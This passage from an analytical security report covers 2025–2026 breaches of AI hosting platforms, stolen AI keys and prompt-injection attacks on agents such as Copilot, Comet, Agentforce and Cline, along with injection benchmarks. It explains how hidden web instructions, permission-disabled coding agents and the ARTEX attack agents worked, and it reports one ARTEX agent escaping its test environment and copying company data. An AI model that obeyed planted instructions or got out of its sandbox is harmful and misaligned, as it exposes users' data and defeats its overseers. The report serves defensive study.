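Finding no evidence of access doesn't prove that there was none. The strength of that finding depends on the logs, and Vercel did review its records of who had read which variables. A bigger limitation is that a password stored in an unreadable variable must still become readable for the customer's program to use it. An attacker who controls the machine that builds or runs the program can capture it at that point.

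In October 2026, an attacker breached Railway, another hosting company. Railway encrypted its customers' variables, but its build scheduler kept a history of each job, including the secrets passed to it, and the attacker read some of those histories. The attacker later decrypted further variables. Encryption in storage protects little if an attacker gains access to something that is allowed to decrypt the data. Vercel's sensitive variables seem to have stayed secret because the systems that Vercel's attacker reached had no way to show them.

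The measure takes little effort, since customers only need to tick a box and keep their own copy of the value. Many hadn't ticked the box, and Vercel responded by strengthening its default settings.

### Stolen keys to AI models

Railway was one of many companies breached. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) report that at least nine companies that host or run AI applications disclosed break-ins in October 2026, and they added three more in early November. Most of these companies don't sell agents, but people who build agents keep their keys there, so the host is in the same position as a vendor that stores tokens. According to all the public reports, the attackers looked for environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models.

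According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account, the attacker began probing the build system at 06:50 UTC on October 20. At 07:28 the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read files outside the space assigned to a build, and found a credential that the build servers used. The credential was meant only for finishing builds, for example by storing the results, but the scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. Through it the attacker also obtained a copy of Railway's internal code. With that code, the attacker could set many AI agents searching for further weaknesses at once.

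An alert woke an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the attacker got in. Railway revoked the credential at 17:28 and thought the problem was over, but the attacker found another way in. Railway evicted the attacker at 09:24 the next morning, about 26 hours after the first exploit. By then the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces (the accounts in which customers keep their projects), or about 100,000 workspaces. Railway stopped all customers' builds twice during the response and ended every user's session afterwards.

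Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, adds that Railway asked the AI companies to revoke all exposed keys without waiting for signs of abuse. Even so, TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that thieves used about $740,000 worth of AI on the stolen keys, or $7.40 for each of 100,000 workspaces. The thieves' income was presumably lower, because stolen access sells at a discount. If they got 10% of the list price, they earned $74,000, or 74 cents per workspace. That is too little to justify breaking into a single workspace, so the attack makes sense only because one break-in opened so many.

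A single key can be worth nearly as much. In March 2026 somebody stole one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of AI credits. Nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR wasn't paying for the credits, which may explain the delay. Stolen keys evidently vary widely in value, as Herley's account of targeted attacks requires, and thieves can find the valuable ones by trying them all.

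Read and McCarthy observed this sorting at two companies whose keys had leaked from one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone made a single call on each key in a one-minute sweep across several organizations. The call requested Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. Over the next few days, an automated job made between 14 and 120 calls a day on each key, apparently just to check that it was still valid. After four days, the thieves began using one of the keys heavily, making about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or roughly seven a second, and 90% of them succeeded.

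The victim could have prevented nearly all of the loss by replacing the key at any time in the four days between the test and the flood of calls. But 14 calls a day are easy to miss on an account that normally makes thousands.

Stolen AI access also avoids the step that held back Herley's password thieves, because a call can't be reversed once a model has answered it. Read and McCarthy describe brokers who resell access to AI models, so a thief doesn't have to find customers. They suggest that part of the demand comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Cooper and colleagues believe the Railway thieves' buyers wanted the access for distillation. Read and McCarthy also mention an allegation on social media that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

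Old credentials accounted for much of the damage at Zeabur, a smaller host. The attacker used the company's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million variable records from 321,810 accounts, roughly ten per account. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and dated from January 2024. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after another breach in August but missed these, so a complete list of its tokens could have been among its best security investments. The company is closing by the end of the year.

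Northflank, a British hosting company, responded quickly to a breach, but its customers still lost keys. It received an alert at 11:43 UTC on October 30 and applied its first network fix 19 minutes later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). It told customers to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their variables, and some of them found strangers using their AI keys. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that the company didn't reveal how the attackers got in, which AI providers' keys they used or how many customers lost keys. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, disclosed even less. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), a November 1 statement by Trigger.dev's chief technology officer, says only that an attacker read the variables of some organizations and that the company had blocked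 the exploit and written to those organizations.

### When thieves put the victim's agent to work

In August 2025, an attacker published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building and testing code, after stealing publishing access through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows. The altered versions stayed online for about five hours. When a programmer installed one, a script searched the computer for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If it found one, it ran the agent with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to search the disk and list files worth stealing.

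The script then uploaded what it found to public pages in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets on those pages. In a second wave, the thieves used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private code repositories public.

The programmers paid for the search, as in the experiments with coding editors described earlier. But the script was already running on their computers and could search without the agents, some of which refused to help. Without any agents, the thieves would have stolen less, but the theft would still have happened. The script also instructed the agents directly from inside the computer, so the attack wasn't prompt injection.

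Prompt injection played a part in an attack on Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's developers had set up an AI model to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of this model by putting text in a report's title and, through several further steps, obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. About a week after Khan made this public, someone published an altered version of Cline, which users downloaded roughly 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan concluded that another person had found his test of the flaw and used it in the attack. The altered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers and apparently did nothing worse.

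The attacker used the injection to get a publishing token, then used the token to gain access to 4,000 computers. An injection can therefore affect far more than one company when the hijacked agent runs at a supplier.

### Intruders who weren't thieves

Two more break-ins from the autumn of 2026 would inflate any list of criminal attacks if included. On November 2, WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, reported in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that an intruder had used an AI attack framework to copy data from a tool its sales staff used. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explained that a researcher had been testing ARTEX, a free program that runs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, when the agent escaped from its test environment. The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

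The case still shows how much an attacker can reach through one connected tool. The sales tool drew on the customer database, the support system and customers' chat messages, much as the sales manager's assistant does. One guessable credential, which a developer had intended for tests, opened all of it to anyone on the internet. The tool did not limit the number of requests. The agent first got in on October 25, and WorkOS noticed only on October 30, after the bulk copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems.

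The other intruder was Cathedral, a security start-up that directed its AI agents at Anthropic's business systems in October. Cathedral claims the agents got in through other companies' software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, identifies the systems reached as sales, personnel and IT.

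Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but denied that Cathedral had reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) also reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral got in touch, and that it closed the access the same day.

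The two accounts differ mainly on how serious the exposure was. They agree that software agents can get into a leading AI company's business systems from the outside in less than half a day, which is the part that matters for costs. Cathedral got in through ordinary business software and did not need to trick Claude.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Most published demonstrations use prompt injection. The best known is EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security published in June 2025. It worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an email. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot fetched the email along with other material and followed the instructions in it. Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and the user's program sent the data out when it automatically loaded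 the image. The attack could expose anything Copilot could fetch for that user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that nobody had used it against them.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. In March 2026 the security company Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could take over this agent. One version of the attack read files from the user's computer. Another could take over the user's whole 1Password vault if the password manager was installed and unlocked in the browser. This required no flaw of the usual sort in 1Password, because the hijacked agent controlled a browser that 1Password already trusted. Perplexity fixed the problem on its side before Zenity published, and 1Password offered stricter settings.

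Eight months later, an attacker broke into 1Password by a much older method. 1Password (2026) reported on November 25 that the attacker had got into an employee's work GitHub account, read source code and added malicious code to some of the company's internal services. The code copied customers' names and email addresses. The vaults stayed safe because 1Password doesn't hold the keys that open them. The attack affected many more users than the demonstration, which had threatened one user's entire vault.

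In December 2025, the security company Aikido described a risk with coding agents on GitHub that later materialized at Cline. Some projects gave an agent from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI access to the project's secrets while letting it read problem reports and proposed changes, which any stranger can write. Aikido found this setup at at least five of the 500 largest American companies. Google's own Gemini CLI was exposed, and Google fixed it within four days. Other projects had to change their own settings.

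Companies can build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. In August 2025, Zenity used Copilot Studio to copy a customer service agent that Microsoft had showcased. By emailing the copy's public address, Zenity got it to describe its tools and then hand over customer records. Microsoft said that later changes stopped the attack from working. In September, Noma Security published an attack on Agentforce that began with an enquiry submitted through the sales form on a company's website. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent could send customer data to an outside web address. Agentforce allowed data to go only to approved addresses, but the registration of one had lapsed, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce took the address back and tightened its list.

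All of these agents met Willison's three conditions for data theft. The vendors mostly closed the route by which data could leave, as Willison recommends, but the models can still confuse data with instructions. The same attack could work again if an attacker finds another route, and Salesforce's list shows how easily that can happen.

Programs that connect agents to other systems also have more ordinary weaknesses. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol. In controlled tests, its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon's cloud division. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of those it reported privately remained unfixed.

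### Counting the losses

Nine of the attacks above involved a hostile intruder and a documented loss. The table leaves out WorkOS and Cathedral because no criminal was involved, and 1Password because the target wasn't an AI tool or a host for one.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | What the attacker took or did |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | vendor's GitHub account, then customers' tokens | data from many Salesforce accounts |
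| Nx, August 2025 | altered software package | at least 2,349 secrets |
| Cline, February 2026 | prompt injection, then a publishing token | about 4,000 downloads of an altered version |
| METR, March 2026 | stolen AI key | about $600,000 of AI use |
| Vercel, April 2026 | AI supplier, then an employee's accounts | readable variables of some customers |
| Zeabur, October 2026 | leaked internal credentials | 3.2 million variable records |
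| Railway, October 2026 | software flaw, then an internal credential | variables from up to 100,000 workspaces, about $740,000 of AI use |
| Northflank, October 2026 | not disclosed | customers' AI keys |
| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | exploit, no details disclosed | variables of some organizations |

The three routes overlap, so the totals add up to more than nine. In eight attacks, all but the METR case, the victims included customers or users who lost something because a supplier failed. Attackers used stolen credentials to get further in at least seven, counting Nx and Cline, where they needed a publishing token. Only the Cline attack used prompt injection, and the attacker still needed a token to exploit it.

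The difference is larger when measured in money. Thieves used stolen keys to run up about $1.34 million in AI charges at METR and through Railway. No comparable sum from prompt injection appears in these reports.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation for vendors with many customers. Thieves can also use a stolen key directly, without relying on an agent that may refuse or misunderstand their instructions. They have buyers for AI keys, but would have to search a sales manager's mail for anything they could sell.

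### Why the count is biased

Disclosure rules make some kinds of attack more likely to become public than others. European law requires companies to report most leaks of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours, and listed American companies must tell investors about serious incidents within four business days of judging them serious. A vendor that loses the data or keys of thousands of customers can hardly avoid publicity anyway, because the customers have to replace their keys. But if a planted email makes one company's AI assistant forward a contract, the contract may contain no personal data that has to be reported, and no outsider needs to do anything, so the company can keep quiet.

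Victims also have to notice an attack before they can report it. A thief with a stolen token often connects from an unfamiliar address or with unfamiliar software, and stolen AI keys eventually produce a bill, though METR still missed the theft for weeks. A hijacked assistant gives neither sign. Some credential thieves are also unusually easy to catch at the moment. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes criminals whose AI agents try so many ways in at once, and label their own work so openly, that standard monitoring detects them. The paper lists another twenty related incidents in the three weeks before November 23, so the nine in the table are far from a complete list.

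Publicity distorts the evidence on both injection and platform break-ins. Security companies sell to customers who worry about attacks. Alt Security took its findings to *Newsweek* within days of Anthropic's stock market debut, and Cathedral gained far more attention by breaking into Anthropic than it would have by breaking into an unknown firm. A clever injection makes a good conference talk, so demonstrations of injection are plentiful whether or not criminals use it. McCarthy, Ramati and Read work for Wiz, which sells protection against the platform break-ins it counts. That is no reason to doubt the incidents, which the victims themselves disclosed, but Wiz had an interest in presenting them as a single wave.

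The count of known attacks can't show that injection is rare, because nobody knows what share of each kind becomes public. Suppose companies discover and disclose half of all thefts that start with a credential or a supplier, but only 5% of those that start with an injection. Eight known cases of the first kind would then imply 16 real ones, and the one known injection would imply 20. These rates are invented, but a tenfold difference is quite possible.

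Unless undetected or unreported injections are extremely common, thefts from vendors and hosts have so far harmed many more customers than injections have. To match the potential reach of the Drift theft alone, attackers would have to hijack agents at some 700 companies, and nearly all of those companies would have to miss the attack or not report it. The October break-ins at Zeabur and Railway exposed several hundred thousand accounts and workspaces in a week. This difference could shrink quickly if attackers hijack a supplier's own agent, because a single message could then give them access to as many customers as a stolen token can.

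## Field measurements: what agents expose and what attackers do

Incident reports don't include attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet. Researchers can partly fill this gap with evidence that doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. Some have counted the tools and credentials that an attacker could use. Others have searched the web for planted instructions, studied cloud service logs or read what criminals write to each other.

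### Harmless tools that combine into a theft

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers to count how many could supply at least one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, by taking in an outsider's text, reading private data or sending data out. Few tools can do all three alone. A tool that fetches web pages usually can't open the user's files, and a tool that opens files usually can't send mail. But an agent connected to all of them can pass what it gets from one tool to the next, so an instruction on a web page can make it open a file and mail the contents to a stranger. This can happen even when no server is malicious and each works as its makers intended.

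The servers came from two public directories and a list on GitHub. A language model classified each tool by whether its description suggested it could perform any of the three steps, and three reviewers checked the classifications. This left 5,666 suspect tools. Zhao and colleagues then had an agent use each one to test whether it did what its description suggested. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

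| Step in the theft | Example | Tools | Servers | Kind of server where it is most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take in outside text | fetch a web page | 487 | 128 | social media (28% of servers) |
| Read private data | open a local file | 406 | 155 | software development and testing (29%) |
| Send data out | send an email | 190 | 96 | communication and email (37%) |

Only two tools and two servers covered all three steps by themselves. One of these tools runs any command the model gives it, so it can fetch a page, open a file and upload the file. The other tools can cover all three steps only in combination. Taking one tool for each step gives about 37.6 million combinations, but a combination matters only if somebody connects all its tools to the same agent.

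The counts allow a rough estimate of how this risk grows with the number of connections. If an owner picked servers at random from the collection, an agent with five of them would have less than a 5% chance of covering all three steps. The chance would be about 21% with ten servers and about 60% with 20. Real owners instead choose tools that are useful together, and three can be enough. Zhao and colleagues describe web fetching, file access and Gmail as a typical office set-up.

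They also tested such combinations by building ten chains from popular tools and attacking each one ten times in Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent. They set the agent to act without asking for approval. Data reached the attacker in 36 of the 100 attempts, and at least once with nine of the ten chains. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a planning tool and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it is harder to lead a model from one tool to the next when the tools have little to do with each other. This puts businesses at greater risk, because they connect tools that are used for the same work.

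The choice of model mattered even more. In a separate test of the web, file and mail chain in five agent programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The models and servers date from 2025, so neither set of numbers describes today's agents.

The census probably undercounts the dangerous tools in its sample. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others wouldn't run reliably. The figures for email look especially low. Of 54 communication and email servers, the census lists only three that take in outside text and nine that read private data, although any tool that opens a mailbox does both.

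However, a published server isn't necessarily one that people use. Of the 370 servers with risky tools, 82 had at least 100 GitHub stars, which show that programmers noticed them but not that companies installed them. The sample also contains only servers packaged to run on the user's own computer, so it leaves out connections that an AI vendor runs for its customers, such as those of the sales manager's assistant.

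### Planted instructions on the web

An outsider can exploit a chain of tools only if the agent reads the outsider's instruction. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess each passage's purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally checked the results by hand.

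Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. A count based on phrases alone would therefore exaggerate the danger enormously. The remaining instructions had several aims:

- pranks, such as making an AI assistant change its tone
- guidance on how to summarize the page
- promotion of the site's own business over its competitors
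- keeping agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading
- theft of data
- destruction, such as deleting all the files on the user's computer

Google found few attempts at theft, and the example it published was a website owner's experiment. It judged the commands to delete files unlikely to work. Hardly anyone had copied the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

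Google reported that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google gave no totals, so we can't tell from its search what share of web pages is dangerous. If there were few malicious instructions to begin with, a few more hobbyists running experiments could account for the whole increase.

The archive also leaves out the places where a serious attacker would most likely plant instructions. It contains no sites that require a login, which excludes most social media, and no private email, calendars or shared documents. Microsoft reports that email was the most common way its attack testers saw false information placed in an agent's memory.

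In a study published in March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks used its own monitoring data to identify 22 techniques for hiding or wording instructions in web pages. Some pages use a script to assemble the instruction only after the page has loaded, so a search of saved pages for known phrases would easily miss it. The company rated attacks by what the attacker wanted, because it could rarely see whether an attack had worked.

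| Severity | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | disrupt the agent's output | make it include a recipe for flan |
| Medium | influence a judgement | have it call a job applicant extremely qualified |
| High | make money | have it approve a scam or send a payment |
| Critical | destroy or leak data | have it delete a database or reveal a company's contacts |

Palo Alto Networks found a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, whose seller wanted to fool AI systems that check advertisements. The page contained 24 injection attempts hidden in different ways, such as in zero-size text or text placed far off screen. Repeating the same instruction 24 times takes a scammer little effort, and only one version has to get past the filters. The company knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against an ad checker in use.

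An ad checker is worth attacking even if it has no access to secrets, because it can approve advertisements. Counting an agent's data connections would miss this risk.

Palo Alto Networks says that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon, while Google says that attackers haven't yet used the published research on a large scale. The companies' evidence conflicts much less than their descriptions do. Both found real attempts, some with serious aims, and neither measured how many agents followed the injected instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another security company, Forcepoint, published more real examples in the same week as Google.

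One campaign shows how criminals might make money from prompt injection without stealing data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found a fake documentation page for a Python library. The page contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error, by paying the attackers in cryptocurrency. The attackers had pushed the page up the search rankings, so they didn't need to break into a popular site to get agents to read it. They also didn't need money mules, since nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

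The low price is probably deliberate, since an owner who lets an agent spend small sums may never check a $3 charge. But the attackers then need many victims. If building and promoting the page cost $600, they would break even only after 200 payments. The same site also tried to cheat human programmers, which spread the cost over two groups of victims.

A scan of planted text alone would underestimate how many agents now read the web. Microsoft found AI browsers in daily use at more than 40% of the organizations in its data. Daily use could mean only a few employees at each organization, and the organizations are presumably Microsoft's customers, which may not be typical. Even so, a page that few AI agents read in 2025 may have many more AI readers now, at no extra cost to whoever planted the instruction.

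### What a cloud provider sees

Cloud providers can see attacks that never reach the public web. In the records of AI systems running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity:

- inserting malicious links (52%)
- jailbreaks (16%)
- abuse of tools and agents (12%)
- abuse of identities and credentials (10%)

These percentages are consistent with the incident reports, in which stolen credentials did most of the damage, because the percentages measure activity and the reports measure harm. An attacker may need hundreds of jailbreak attempts to get anything useful, while a valid key can work the first time. Suppose 1% of 520 malicious links succeed, as do half of 100 attempts with stolen credentials. The credentials would then cause about 50 break-ins and the links about five, although there were five times as many links. These success rates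 are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't divide its budget according to how often it sees each kind of attack.

The records also cover only part of the problem. If a thief takes tokens from an AI vendor and uses them to query a customer database directly, the attack never touches the AI system. Some of the jailbreaks may not involve agents' connections, because many people who jailbreak a model only want answers it would normally refuse to give.

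### Agents that search for keys

An attacker with a working credential doesn't need to plant instructions. Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials in the identity directories of 2,500 organizations, an average of 16 each. An identity directory is the list of users and programs that a company's login system recognizes. The count includes all credentials, not only those of agents, and doesn't show how many still worked. Microsoft published the count to introduce a product that finds such credentials, so it had an incentive to make the problem look large.

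Criminals used to spend their own time searching through so much material for a usable key. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who gave this work to AI agents. They used ARTEX, the free attack program that had escaped from a researcher's test and broken into WorkOS. The agents searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programmers sometimes publish by mistake with their code. With such a secret, which works like an application's password, the agents signed in as the application and then acted inside the organization that used the application.

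Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) retraces one of these attacks:

1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's secret.
2. It used the secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organizations.
3. It requested data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, but the requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface.
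4. About 28 seconds later, it tried again with the right version and succeeded.

The agent began to copy data five minutes after it started searching, and no person had to correct its mistake. At that speed, one agent could reach 288 such victims a day. The FBI reported that attackers in some ARTEX intrusions took just under three hours to choose a target and gain privileged access, which would allow eight intrusions a day. The SolarWinds attackers exploited about 100 victims in nine months. These times come from successful attacks, so they don't include searches that found nothing. They also apply only to victims who had left a working key in public.

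The sign-ins began on October 28 and came from a single internet address, according to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026). In one case, the attackers copied data and further credentials and also used the victim's Azure AI services, so AI access was again part of what they were after. A company can easily block one address, and the security company Todyl had published research on a campaign from the same address a day before Microsoft's report. The attackers may not have cared about being recognized, because a theft that takes five minutes is over before most security teams have read the first alert.

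This method doesn't require the victim to have an AI agent. But each agent a company connects through OAuth adds another application whose secret somebody could publish by accident.

Banning ARTEX wouldn't solve the problem. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored and wrote the Help Net Security article. It counted about 45 attack programs of this type, including variants of the same program. Only four came with a tool made for finding secrets, but GitGuardian argues that the others don't need one because an agent that can run commands and read web pages can find secrets anyway.

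Microsoft's view of such attacks changed quickly during 2026. In March, it considered criminal use of AI agents to be at an early stage and not yet widespread, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* still said that a person typically took part in AI-assisted attacks. By October, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358 was using ARTEX against financial companies, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

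Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (late November 2026) names six groups that use the program. Two are Chinese and two North Korean, judging by the names Microsoft gives them. The groups use it to do familiar work faster, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and breaking into web applications. Spies and criminals therefore have the same tool, but criminals benefit more from its speed because they usually have more targets.

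### What criminals write on forums

Most criminals seem to have gained much less from AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on underground forums, where people trade tools and advice for online crime. They picked out 97,895 discussions related to AI from a collection of more than 100 million posts. These discussions ran from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Software sorted them by topic, and the researchers read 3,203 closely. One researcher looked through more than 20,000 others. The researchers later extended the period to July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 discussions, and read another 575.

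They found plenty of interest in AI but little change in how criminals break into computers. Beginners gained little from AI because they couldn't tell when its code was wrong and could already get working scripts from others. Experienced programmers saved some time on routine work. AI made more difference in schemes that were already largely automatic and earned little per victim, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising income, running fake social media accounts and romance scams.

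Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion on the forums of exploiting companies' chatbots or agents, only speculation about news stories and a few remarks about badly made websites. They also found no market there for agents that run criminals' servers or turn stolen goods into money. They argue that if such methods worked well, somebody would have started selling tools or guides, as happened with earlier techniques.

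That argument is stronger for methods criminals want to sell than for those they want to keep secret. A gang that knows how to steal through AI office assistants would lose its advantage by telling competitors, and vendors would block the method once it became public. The forums are also open to anyone. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see private groups or larger criminal organizations, and that some discussion may have moved to services such as Telegram.

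Safety measures appear to have made AI models harder for criminals to misuse. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Many turned to models that run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found these slower and less capable. The researchers were generally critical of AI companies and said readers might not expect them to find such safety measures effective.

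In the first half of 2026, forum users adopted Claude widely, mostly for ordinary programming. Many then complained that they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. Herley found a similar problem with stolen passwords, which were easier to get than to turn into money.

These findings conflict less with Microsoft's reports than they first seem to. The forum data end in July 2026, three months before Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial companies, and exclude the government groups on Microsoft's list. Both sources describe AI mainly as a way to do existing work faster. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a few capable groups have become better at using AI while most criminals haven't.

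This is only limited comfort for defenders. The number of criminals who know a method largely determines the number of victims when each attack takes a person's time. But if software carries out the attacks, one group can reach thousands of victims, so a method can do great damage before it becomes common. ARTEX is also free and accepts instructions in plain language, which removes two of the usual reasons a method spreads slowly.

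### What access sells for

Market prices could show whether an agent's connections make it more valuable to criminals. Hughes and colleagues saw an active trade in accounts for AI services. Many buyers wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits, and others wanted to get around a ban. After January 2026, the researchers also saw more sellers take money for access to Claude and deliver nothing.

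This kind of fraud lowers the price that thieves who deliver working accounts can charge. If a working account is worth $20 to a buyer but half of the sellers deliver nothing, the buyer should pay no more than $10. This is another reason to expect thieves to earn less than one might infer from their victims' AI bills.

The asking price also differs from what buyers pay. In 2023, one forum user offered to make fake nude pictures of real women with AI for $1 each, or $75 for 90. The advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought them. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, since a rising price could mean that AI companies' safeguards have made the pictures harder to produce. Advertised prices can still be useful for this if sellers exaggerate by about the same amount every year.

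A researcher could use the same approach for access to companies, comparing completed sales for firms of similar size and with similar privileges, some with a connected agent and some without. None of the studies described here reports a price for access to a company's agent, so they give no evidence that it sells at a premium. They also don't show how prices for corporate logins, browser cookies or cloud keys vary with privileges or company size.

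A premium could be hard to see even if it existed. A thief who steals customer database tokens from an AI vendor would probably sell them as access to the databases, without mentioning the agent. A planted instruction is difficult to sell, because a buyer who has seen it can copy it and a vendor may block it the next day. A stolen login session for an office assistant would be easier to sell, but the buyer would pay less because it would stop working when the session expired or the owner logged out.

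## Attack experiments: how often hijacking works and what it costs

Whether an attack is profitable depends partly on how often attempts succeed and what each one costs. Incident reports rarely give either number, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Researchers can count them by attacking their own copies of agents in simulated offices, shops and software projects. They publish success rates more often than costs, so readers usually have to estimate costs from the number of attempts and the price of the AI model.

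### How researchers build a test

A test of the sales manager's assistant could begin with a harmless task, such as summarizing the morning's mail. The researchers plant an instruction in one of the emails telling the assistant to do something the manager never asked for, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger. After the run, a judge decides whether the assistant followed the planted instruction. The judge can be a person, a program that checks the outbox, or a second AI model that reads a record of the run. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the assistant followed the instruction. This method goes back to AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, and some newer tests still use its security checks.

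Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, avoided AI judges by giving each attack a unique marker, such as a made-up code that the model would print only if it obeyed. A simple program then searched the output for the marker. They also ran every task without the planted text. The marker never appeared in those runs, so the attacks must have caused it in the others. With no defences in place, the results varied enormously:

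| Planted text | What counted as success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| an instruction in a document the model had to summarize | printing the marker | 0 of 16 |
| another customer's record, with an instruction to reveal it | printing the secret | 3 of 16 |
| a tool's output that asked for a forbidden action | proposing that action | 15 of 16 |

The average success rate was 37.5%, which isn't representative of any of the three attacks. Alpay and Alpay tested two very small models with attacks that didn't adapt, so their rates don't carry over to commercial agents. The marker method also misses secrets that a model reveals in other words, and it counts a merely proposed action as a success, even if other software would have blocked it.

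Small choices in how researchers present the planted text can greatly change how often an attack works. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the study of share-trading agents, false news changed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions when the researchers put it at the end of the input and labelled it as adversarial. When they put the same text at the top as an ordinary headline, it changed 46% of them.

### One attempt or 200

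VentureBeat reports attack success rates from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

In about a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have succeeded almost every time. Some cases must therefore be much harder to hijack than others, and an attacker who keeps failing against a hard one gains little by continuing. Calculations that treat attempts as independent, like the earlier one in which a spy had a 92% chance after 50 attempts, can overstate the value of persistence.

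A criminal with 200 attempts would do better to spread them across many assistants. If real assistants resembled these test cases, one attempt on each of 200 assistants would hijack about 36 of them, while 200 attempts on one assistant would hijack at most one. A spy who needs one particular mailbox can't spread the attempts, so the relevant figure is 78.6%, provided nobody notices the failures.

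An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Tests with a fixed list of attacks don't measure this, and they become easier over time because developers can train new models to resist known attacks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks of 0.41% against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If these are rates per attempt, an attacker needs about 244 attempts per success against Fable 5 and 48 against Opus 4.8.

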